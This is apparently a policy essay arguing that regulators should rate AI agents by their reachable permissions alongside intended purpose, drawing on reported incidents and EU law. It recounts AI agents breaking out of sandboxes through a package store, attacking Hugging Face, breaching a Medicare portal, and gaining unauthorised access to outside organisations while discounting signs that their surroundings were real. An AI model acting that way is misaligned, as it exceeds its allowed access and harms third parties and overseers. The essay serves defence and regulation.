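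Someone rating the agent might still have seen a more general danger. The agent could send requests to public websites, it ran on a model that was good at finding flaws, and its usual safeguards were off, so it could potentially reach any public server with a suitable flaw. That would have been a reason to restrict the agent, but not a reason to expect trouble at Medicare in particular, since a great many servers fit that description.

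### Anthropic's four incidents

In the four cases that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the agents' access differed from what everyone involved had been told. The models were doing security exercises and had been told that their targets were simulated and that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration in a test environment that involved a third party had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the first three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

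A permission graph based on the plan for these tests would have left out the test environment's connection to the internet. A graph based on a scan of the real network would have shown it, and that connection alone was a reason not to start. The most useful check would have been simply to try opening a public website from inside the test environment.

The instructions could not replace that check, and they may have made things worse. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. The assessment still called the behaviour misaligned and reckless. An analyst who calculated these agents' reach from a scan would have got it right whatever the models believed.

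### Reach depends on the model

Until now, permitted reach has served as an upper limit, but that limit holds only as long as the software enforces its own permissions. If a model can find new flaws, permitted reach becomes a lower limit:

> permitted reach ⊆ what the agent could reach ⊆ everything it is connected to

(A weak model may not be able to use all its permissions, but a worst-case rating counts them all.) Where an agent falls between the two limits depends on how good its model is at breaking into systems. Two agents with the same tools and credentials can therefore differ in reach if they run on different models.

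The best evidence for this comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI has built. The designers of earlier networks had planted a weak route for models to find, but this one had no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound. So people who find attack paths professionally helped design the network, and they presumably didn't know of the routes that the models later found.

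AISI tried three OpenAI models on it, without human help and with cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is close to a controlled experiment on reach. The network was the same, and an analyst would have drawn the same permission graph for all three models. The oldest never reached the goal, while the newer two reached it in every completed run. (If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still very high.)

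According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, so the contrast may be less sharp than the table suggests. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. The result is therefore good evidence of how far a model can spread inside a network, but weaker evidence of whether it could get in from outside or escape notice in a real company.

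Models have quickly become better at attacking test networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the easier of AISI's networks, which was small, weakly defended and had a planted route. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a much harder network on every attempt.

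Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels probably don't match very closely how difficult the challenges are for a model.

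Numbers like these could go into an expected score. Suppose the company has made both repairs to Agent A, and the only remaining path to payments needs a new flaw in the ticket system. If the chance of finding and using one were the same as on Irregular's medium challenges, payments would add 15 to A's expected score with the older model and 30 with the newer one. The real chance could be very different, since the ticket system may have no such flaw. Still, A's supplier could raise the score by upgrading the model, without anyone changing a permission, so a company should recalculate whenever the model changes.

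### Mapping flaws that nobody has found

An analyst can account for unknown flaws, which a map can't show, by assuming that one exists and working out what would follow, as MulVAL's users could. For an agent, the analyst would assume that one service the agent can contact has an exploitable flaw, recalculate the agent's reach, and repeat this for each service.

The incidents show what the extra step would have added:

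| Case | Uses listed in the AI Act | Permitted reach | Permitted reach plus one unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | No warning | Other agents, if the graph includes text | Also the internet |
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | No warning | Anything open to the public online | Also systems behind public websites |
| Hugging Face break-in | No warning | Package store and other agents | Internet, and accounts with exposed credentials |
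| Medicare portal | No warning | The portal's public pages | The portal's server |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No warning | Internet, if someone scanned the real network | Also systems behind public websites |

With one assumed flaw, the package store becomes a route to the internet. Assuming that flaw is useful because few services connected to both the sandboxes and the outside world, so OpenAI could have concentrated on those. Reaching Hugging Face's production systems takes at least one more flaw, and the analyst would have to decide how many to assume.

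The method works badly for agents that can already browse the web. If we assume one flaw, such an agent can reach almost any public server, so all web-connected agents get nearly the same rating.

Permissions also still matter. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", so most attackers can apparently still rely on old ones. These attackers often use cheap open models, though, so their current attacks may be a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

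Capable models can also help defenders complete the permission graph. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. They found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let malicious actors impersonate other users. On a permission graph, this would be an "acts as" edge from an intruder to other people's accounts. The configuration had always allowed this, so a complete graph of permitted reach should have included it.

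### Whether isolation still sets a limit

No model, however clever, can attack a computer it can't send anything to. If a company puts an agent in an isolated network and verifies that nothing leads out, the agent can reach only that network, whichever model it runs on.

The reply is correct, and Anthropic's conclusion that isolation would have prevented its four incidents supports it. But an "isolated" agent can often still connect to one service. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped a sandboxed agent from connecting directly to the internet. The agent then reached the internet through the package store, which it was allowed to contact and which had outside access.

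The two cases needed different checks. In Anthropic's case, trying to open a public website from inside would have exposed the mistake. In OpenAI's case, the same test would have failed to connect and given false reassurance, because the way out required a flaw that nobody had found yet. OpenAI would have had to list every service that could communicate with both the sandboxes and the outside, and treat each as a possible exit. It could also have copied the necessary packages into the sandboxes beforehand and removed the connection to the store, but this would have made some tasks harder or impossible, which is presumably why the connection existed.

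Even experts can be wrong about what an agent can reach. AISI kept internet access off during the Zero Energy runs, but the setup error gave the models too much access inside the network. Someone who relied on the design documents would have known that the models couldn't reach the internet, but would have underestimated how much of the network they could reach from the start.

Most agents that companies want to use also can't be fully isolated. A help desk assistant, for example, has to contact the ticket system. But a company can isolate the systems it most wants to protect. If nothing within A's reach can contact the payroll network, even through an intermediate service, then a new flaw in the ticket system won't give A a path to payments. This sets a firm limit on A's access to payroll without restricting its other work. That limit is probably the most reliable part of a reach rating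 as models improve, because it depends on the absence of a connection rather than on the quality of software.

### How much the incidents prove

In these cases, rating agents by reach did better than rating them by the Act's list of purposes, but there are several reasons to be careful about generalizing from them.

The cases are a selected sample from AI companies and government testers that searched their own records and published what they found. Many of the agents were doing hacking exercises, and all ran without the safeguards that public models have. None was an office agent like A doing an ordinary job for a customer. The sample also doesn't include every incident, even within these organisations. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of runs. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases.

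These cases are also skewed toward one type of harm. Almost all were break-ins or attempted break-ins, which a permission graph is designed to anticipate. A biased ranking by Agent B would involve no intruder for logs to show, and might never be recorded as an incident. Rating by purpose would probably look much better if the cases were unfair hiring decisions.

There is also no count of high-reach agents that did no harm. Without one, researchers can't compare the incident rates of high-reach and low-reach agents to learn whether reach predicts harm. Suppose five unrelated incidents all involved agents with a route to the internet. Nobody has published the share of all agents that have such a route. If it is 95%, there is a 77% chance that all five would have one anyway (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so the pattern would be very weak evidence that reach predicts harm. If it is only 20%, the chance is about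 0.03%, and the pattern would be strong evidence.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have got online. It found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had four incidents in total, or about one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second because the second group of transcripts is so much broader. Neither search sorted the agents by reach, so neither can show whether reach accounts for the difference.

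OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, presumably with much the same access, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. That means at most a few per cent of agents with similar reach took part. Many of the attackers differed from the other agents because they had been given an impossible task and had found the message board. The agents' reach, together with one flaw, determined what they could do, but it could not have been used to predict which of them would attack. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers are closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones.

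The evidence on individual cases has limits as well. For METR's investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

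Finally, these ratings were made after the incidents. Drawing an edge from a package store to the internet is easy once agents have taken that route, but someone drawing it in April 2026 would have had hundreds of other services to consider. The edge is more convincing for July, because by then agents had already reached the internet through the store once and later taken administrator control of it. For the Medicare portal, almost nothing pointed to that particular server in advance. A fairer test would be to rate many agents now by both methods, seal the results, and compare them with the incidents of the following year.

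## Using reach and purpose together in regulation

An analyst could list everything Agent B can access and still miss the main harm it can do, which is to keep people from getting interviews. The company can't prevent this by removing permissions, because B needs both the folder of applications and the ranked list to do its job.

### Harms that reach misses

Unfair treatment may not show up in any single action. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women, equally qualified on average, apply to a company in a year, and the company interviews 20% of all applicants. If B's rankings lead to interviews for 24% of the men and 16% of the women, about 200 women miss interviews that an even-handed ranking would have given them. Someone could find this bias by comparing the results for men and women, but not by tracing B's access, because every ranking uses the same permission to write the same file.

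A credit-scoring agent may only need to read a loan application and return a number. Nannini and colleagues argue that a score close to the lender's cut-off needs closer human oversight because a wrong outcome is more likely. The agent's permission graph would be the same for an applicant near the cut-off as for one far above it.

An agent may need only a chat window to persuade people. Faroldi (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that a manipulative strategy can consist of actions that each look innocent, so checking them one at a time may not reveal it. Separately from its list of high-risk uses, the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, whether distorting people's behaviour is the objective or only the effect.

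Someone who wants to rate everything by reach could reply that a recruiter who always follows B's list belongs on the graph. An analyst could draw an edge from the list to the interview decision, and the rating would then include the harm.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the analyst still has to judge how severe the harm is. Suppose the recruiter uses a copy of B to rank caterers for the office party and follows that list just as closely. The two agents have the same access and the same edge to a human decision, and only the purpose of the list makes one more serious than the other. To calculate the expected score, the analyst takes the actions from the graph and uses it to help estimate the probabilities, but the severity of an action like B's comes mostly from its purpose. The relevant purpose is what the company uses the list for, which may differ from what the provider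 wrote in the manual.

### Four combinations

A regulator could therefore keep two scales. The reach scale would cover what an agent can do through accounts and software, and the purpose scale would cover its effects through people's decisions. Without this division, B would rate high on both scales because its influence on the recruiter would count twice.

| | Other use | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|
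| Low reach | An agent that summarises meeting notes from one folder: transparency and ordinary security | Agent B: tests for accuracy and bias, human oversight, records of its rankings |
| High reach | Agent A with its path to payments: minimal permissions, approval of irreversible actions, alerts when its reach grows, a way to shut it off | A recruitment agent with access to email and personnel records: both sets of duties, and a check that it can't bypass the recruiter |

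The duties differ because the two agents' risks need different remedies. Testing whether A answers questions about leave correctly would not address its path to payments, just as taking permissions away from B would not fix a biased ranking. A single combined score would hide this difference. An average of the two scales, for example, might place both agents in the middle, although they need almost opposite treatment.

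When both ratings are high, each risk can also make the other worse. The recruitment agents that Nannini and colleagues describe screen CVs, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails, and they connect to the company's email and internal HR database. If such an agent is also allowed to send the emails, it can reject people before anyone has looked at how it ranked them. Whether the company meets the Act's requirement of human oversight then depends on the agent's permissions.

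An inspector could test whether the recruiter's review is required by deleting the recruiter from the graph and repeating the search. If the agent still has a path to a sent rejection, the review is optional. Neither the reach rating nor the purpose rating would reveal this problem alone, which may be the best reason to use them together.

The dividing line on the reach scale could be a certain severity, so that an agent has high reach if it can bring about even one action above it. Regulators would have to publish the severities of common actions, such as sending payments or deleting backups. Otherwise each company would set its own, and would probably set them low.

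### Schemes that already mix the two

Several proposals already cover both what an agent is for and what it can do, but they focus mostly on its direct access.

Nannini and colleagues come closest to a combined method for EU law. They conclude that a provider should begin with a complete inventory of what the agent does to the outside world, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. The first three items describe reach, and the last covers harms like B's.

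The inventory is meant to show which laws apply. For example, an agent that reads a user's inbox to draft replies falls under EU rules on confidential communications as well as data protection law. The inventory doesn't produce a risk level, and the AI Act may impose few obligations based on what it lists. In one of the paper's examples, an accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

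The connected systems in these examples are ones the agent itself calls, such as a banking service or a customer database. The paper recognises that effects can extend beyond those systems. It criticises ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, for having no method of finding the people affected when one agent delegates to others.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, is mainly concerned with who should be liable for harm. It sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, who controls when and how they act, and whether they work in a closed system, a few approved domains or an open environment. The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars, which moves liability from the person in the car to the company behind the technology once the car drives itself. Similarly, the user of a level 1 agent would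 bear most of the liability, and the developer of a level 5 agent would bear more of it.

Autonomy is a poor substitute for reach, though. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator, so it has high autonomy and can do almost nothing. Basing liability on autonomy could also excuse the wrong party. If a company gives a highly autonomous agent an administrator's password, the developer didn't choose to grant that access and may not know about it. Interface accepts that users who expect to escape liability might deploy agents carelessly, and wants both developers and users to keep some liability.

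The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for companies that deploy agents, lists factors that make an agent riskier. Some concern purpose, such as how much error the field can tolerate. More concern access: whether the agent can read sensitive data, contact outside systems, change things or only read them, and undo what it changes. The guidance also warns that one mistake can spread through later steps, and recommends tracing how untrusted data moves through the system. It therefore covers how text passes from one step to the next more closely than how one permission leads to another.

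One of its case studies shows why chains of permissions matter too. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, which Dayos classes as low in severity and fully reversible. That rating is reasonable if people can reset only their own passwords. But if someone tricks the agent into resetting the payroll administrator's password, restoring the password won't recover any money stolen through the account. A score for the type of request can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the account can reach.

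The World Economic Forum has published two schemes under the main title *AI Agents in Action*. One, published in 2025, introduced seven dimensions for classifying agents. Roval AI's practitioner's guide *AI agent risk classification* lists them as function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Use case corresponds roughly to purpose, while authority and environment cover part of reach.

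The follow-up, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), turns classification into a written authorisation for each deployment. The company records the agent's purpose and boundaries, the systems and data it works with, what it may and may not do, and which events need a person's approval. The same agent gets a separate authorisation for each workflow. The company must also consider harms that can occur even when every access control works properly, which would include B's.

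Under the Forum's scheme, agents that work together get a single authorisation, and an agent given a task may use only permissions that both it and the delegating agent hold. The scheme therefore follows chains from agent to agent, but it uses "authority" to mean permissions that somebody has granted, so A's entry might list only permission to start the workflow. A reviewer would find the path to payments by asking whose login the workflow uses. The scheme requires a description of how credentials work, which could prompt the reviewer to ask.

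| Scheme | What it helps decide | Access it counts | How far it follows chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nannini and colleagues | Which EU laws apply | Actions, data flows, connected systems | Mostly direct connections |
| Interface | Who is liable | Closed, limited or open environment | Direct access |
| IMDA | Whether and how to deploy an agent | Data, systems, ability to make changes, reversibility | Untrusted data, but hardly permissions |
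| World Economic Forum | What an agent may do in one workflow | Tools, credentials, permissions | From agent to agent |

None of these schemes centers on searching the accounts behind each tool, so a regulator could adopt any of them and still underestimate A.

### Who could do the calculation

The provider knows what each tool does, which inputs it accepts and what kind of login it needs. Only the deployer can look up whether a workflow runs under the account of someone in IT support, and whether the support group can reset the payroll administrator's password. But the deployer may not know that a tool with a harmless name can also attach files or call another service.

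Providers and deployers therefore have to divide the work. The World Economic Forum has developers document the agent's capabilities, tools and known limitations, while the organisation that adopts it defines its role and authority. For a reach rating, the provider could supply the part of the graph that is the same for every customer, in a machine-readable format. The deployer would join this to its own permission graph and run the search.

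The provider could also declare a maximum reach. A's provider might state that the agent needs to search a wiki, create tickets and edit contact details, and that nobody should connect it to an account that can do more. Like the intended purpose, this limit would hold for every customer, and the provider could write it before the sale. Each deployer would then only have to show that its installation stays within the limit.

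But providers would have an incentive to declare limits so broad that no customer could exceed them. A regulator could discourage this by basing the provider's own duties on those limits, so that a provider that allows its agent to access payroll would have to test the agent for that use.

Some deployers can't see enough of an agent to do their part. IMDA advises companies that buy agents from outside to ask for disclosures, narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls. If they can't get these, it advises them to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. The drug company MSD, another of its case studies, by default confines agents built into purchased software to that software's ecosystem. This is a practical substitute for a calculation, because MSD can limit the agent's reach without understanding everything inside the product.

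### Legal routes in the EU

The EU could bring reach into its rules without rewriting the AI Act, at least for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires their providers to manage risks throughout the system's life, and Article 15 requires appropriate cybersecurity. European standards bodies are drafting a standard for each (prEN 18228 and prEN 18282). Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. Providers would therefore have a strong reason to use a method for calculating reach if either standard included one.

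The cybersecurity standard is the more natural place. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 logically requires limits outside the model. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages, so the software should give it no way to do either, whatever is in its prompt. They also argue that an agent's actions must not exceed the rights of the user who makes the request. A standard could limit the permissions of the accounts behind the agent's tools as well as the agent's own.

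The risk-management standard could cover the whole chain, but Article 9 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that deletes its owner's source code may badly harm the company without putting anyone's rights at stake, so part of what a reach rating measures would fall outside the article. The draft standard is also contentious, with more than 400 requests for reconsideration under review when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

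Faroldi wants the standards to include a separate risk-assessment track for agents, "alongside or in place of" the method based on intended purpose. One measure he suggests adds up the rules an agent might break, weighting each by the probability that the agent breaks it. This resembles an expected reach score. He acknowledges that the measure works only where the agent's surroundings are sufficiently closed. For general agents, he argues, nobody can estimate the probabilities, so such agents may eventually have to follow legal norms much as people do.

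A worst-case reach score avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no probabilities, although a model that can find new software flaws may reach further than its score indicates. Using reach alongside purpose is much better than Faroldi's other option, replacing purpose, because that would remove the reason for testing B.

This applies only to systems already classed as high-risk, which leaves out A. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III under Article 7, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as for the uses already listed. It could perhaps add agents that change personnel or payroll records, since employment is one of the areas. But the entry would still refer to what the provider intends, and A's provider never intended it to touch payroll. The European Parliament and the member states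 would have to amend Article 6 to make high reach a reason for high-risk status in any field.

The Act's duties for deployers offer another partial solution. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions included a maximum reach, a company that gave B's account access to the whole personnel system would violate them. Regulators could then act without deciding whether the change was a substantial modification.

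For now, other laws are more useful for A. Because A can reach personal data through the workflow, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation remains responsible if it deploys an agent and decides why and how the agent processes personal data, however autonomously the agent acts. The organisation must also keep the data secure, which is hard if it doesn't know which agents can reach the data. But the GDPR doesn't protect a code repository that contains no personal data.

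Security law covers more of the graph. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their information systems and technology suppliers. A bank that installed A would therefore have to consider A's risks, whether or not the AI Act lists its purpose. A's provider might also count as a technology supplier under DORA and have to accept certain contract terms. NIS2 sets security duties for organisations in other important sectors.

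The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, including standalone software, so it could require A's provider to protect A against unauthorised access. But according to Nannini and colleagues, the Act can't require that an agent do no harm in normal operation. They conclude that no EU law sets general pre-sale safety requirements for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product.

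The most realistic approach is probably to add the calculation first to security standards, which already require companies to control access, and leave the AI Act's high-risk list based on purpose. Legislators could add reach to the Act later, once a tested method exists.

### Practical objections

Small firms may not be able to afford the work. Similarly, Interface notes that some scholars expect liability to deter smaller companies, though there is little conclusive evidence. The search itself costs almost nothing, and a firm with twenty employees has a small graph. Collecting the data and fixing the problems it shows take more effort, especially if the firm runs everything from one administrator's login, because every agent using it would get the top rating.

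A regulator could exempt firms from the full calculation if their agents stay within a few simple limits, such as a separate account for each agent, access to named folders only and no ability to run commands. Setting up the accounts would cost much less than hiring an analyst and would make the firm safer anyway.

Companies might also split an agent into several parts so that each gets a lower rating. Forbidding this would be awkward because splitting an agent can be good practice. IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than one "all-powerful" agent, and suggests separating IT help from personnel matters, both of which A handles.

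Suppose the company splits A into one agent that searches the wiki and creates tickets and another that starts the workflow. With the invented severities and probabilities used for A before, its expected score of 120 divides like this:

| Agent | Worst case | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wiki and tickets | 80 | 70 |
| Workflow | 100 | 50 |
| Both together | 100 | 120 |

If the law set its threshold at an expected score of 100, both new agents would fall below it, although together they can do everything that A could. If the ticket agent can send requests to the workflow agent, a rating that follows this chain counts the workflow as part of the ticket agent's reach, so splitting A doesn't avoid the threshold. If the two can't communicate, someone who takes over one of them can do less than with A, so the lower rating for each is partly deserved. But the company still faces the same paths.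 A regulator could therefore rate agents both separately and as a group, much as the World Economic Forum authorises agents that work together as one system.

The group rating also matters when an action needs two agents, such as one to request a payment and another to approve it. Rating each agent separately would miss the risk that together they could make a false payment.

A reported graph could help attackers, since it shows the shortest way from an AI office assistant to the payroll. A central database of such graphs from thousands of companies would be an obvious target. But regulators don't need to collect them. A company could keep the graph and report only the rating, the date and a fingerprint of the file. If an inspector later asked for the graph, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it since the report, but not whether it was accurate when the company reported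 it.

The company's own copy of the map remains a risk, so it should be among the company's best-protected files. But not making a map offers little protection, because an intruder can draw much of it with a tool like BloodHound.

Regulators would find reach harder to verify than purpose, which they can check by reading a manual. Under the AI Act, authorities can already demand documentation and in some cases source code, but A's rating depends on the deployer's directory. An inspector can easily confirm that a path exists by checking each edge along it. Ruling out a path is also manageable, because it only requires checking that no edge leads out of the group of nodes the agent reaches. For A after its two repairs, that means checking six nodes.

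Inspectors could also check a random sample of companies. If 10% of companies reported false ratings, checking 50 at random would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If only 1% did, the chance would be about 40%. Independent assessors could do some of the checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify how autonomously an agent behaves, and a certificate of reach could work the same way. It would have to expire when the agent's permissions changed. Assessors paid by the companies they assess would need supervision.

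Rating agents by reach also makes the law less certain for companies. A company's low-reach agent could become a high-reach one overnight because somebody reorganised the directory. It would be unreasonable to fine the company for missing documents that it had no duty to prepare the day before. Intended purpose is far more stable, which is a strong reason to keep it as the trigger for duties that take months to fulfil, such as testing a system for bias.

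Duties based on reach could instead concern how the company responds to changes in what its agent can reach. The law could require the company to check for changes at set intervals, and give it a fixed period to close a new path or accept the stricter rules. A company that found the new path and closed it in time would have complied throughout, even though its agent's rating had briefly been high. A grace period would be too lenient for the most severe actions, because an agent can send a payment in seconds. For those actions, the company should have to suspend the agent, or at least block the action, until it has closed the path or made the action require a person's approval.
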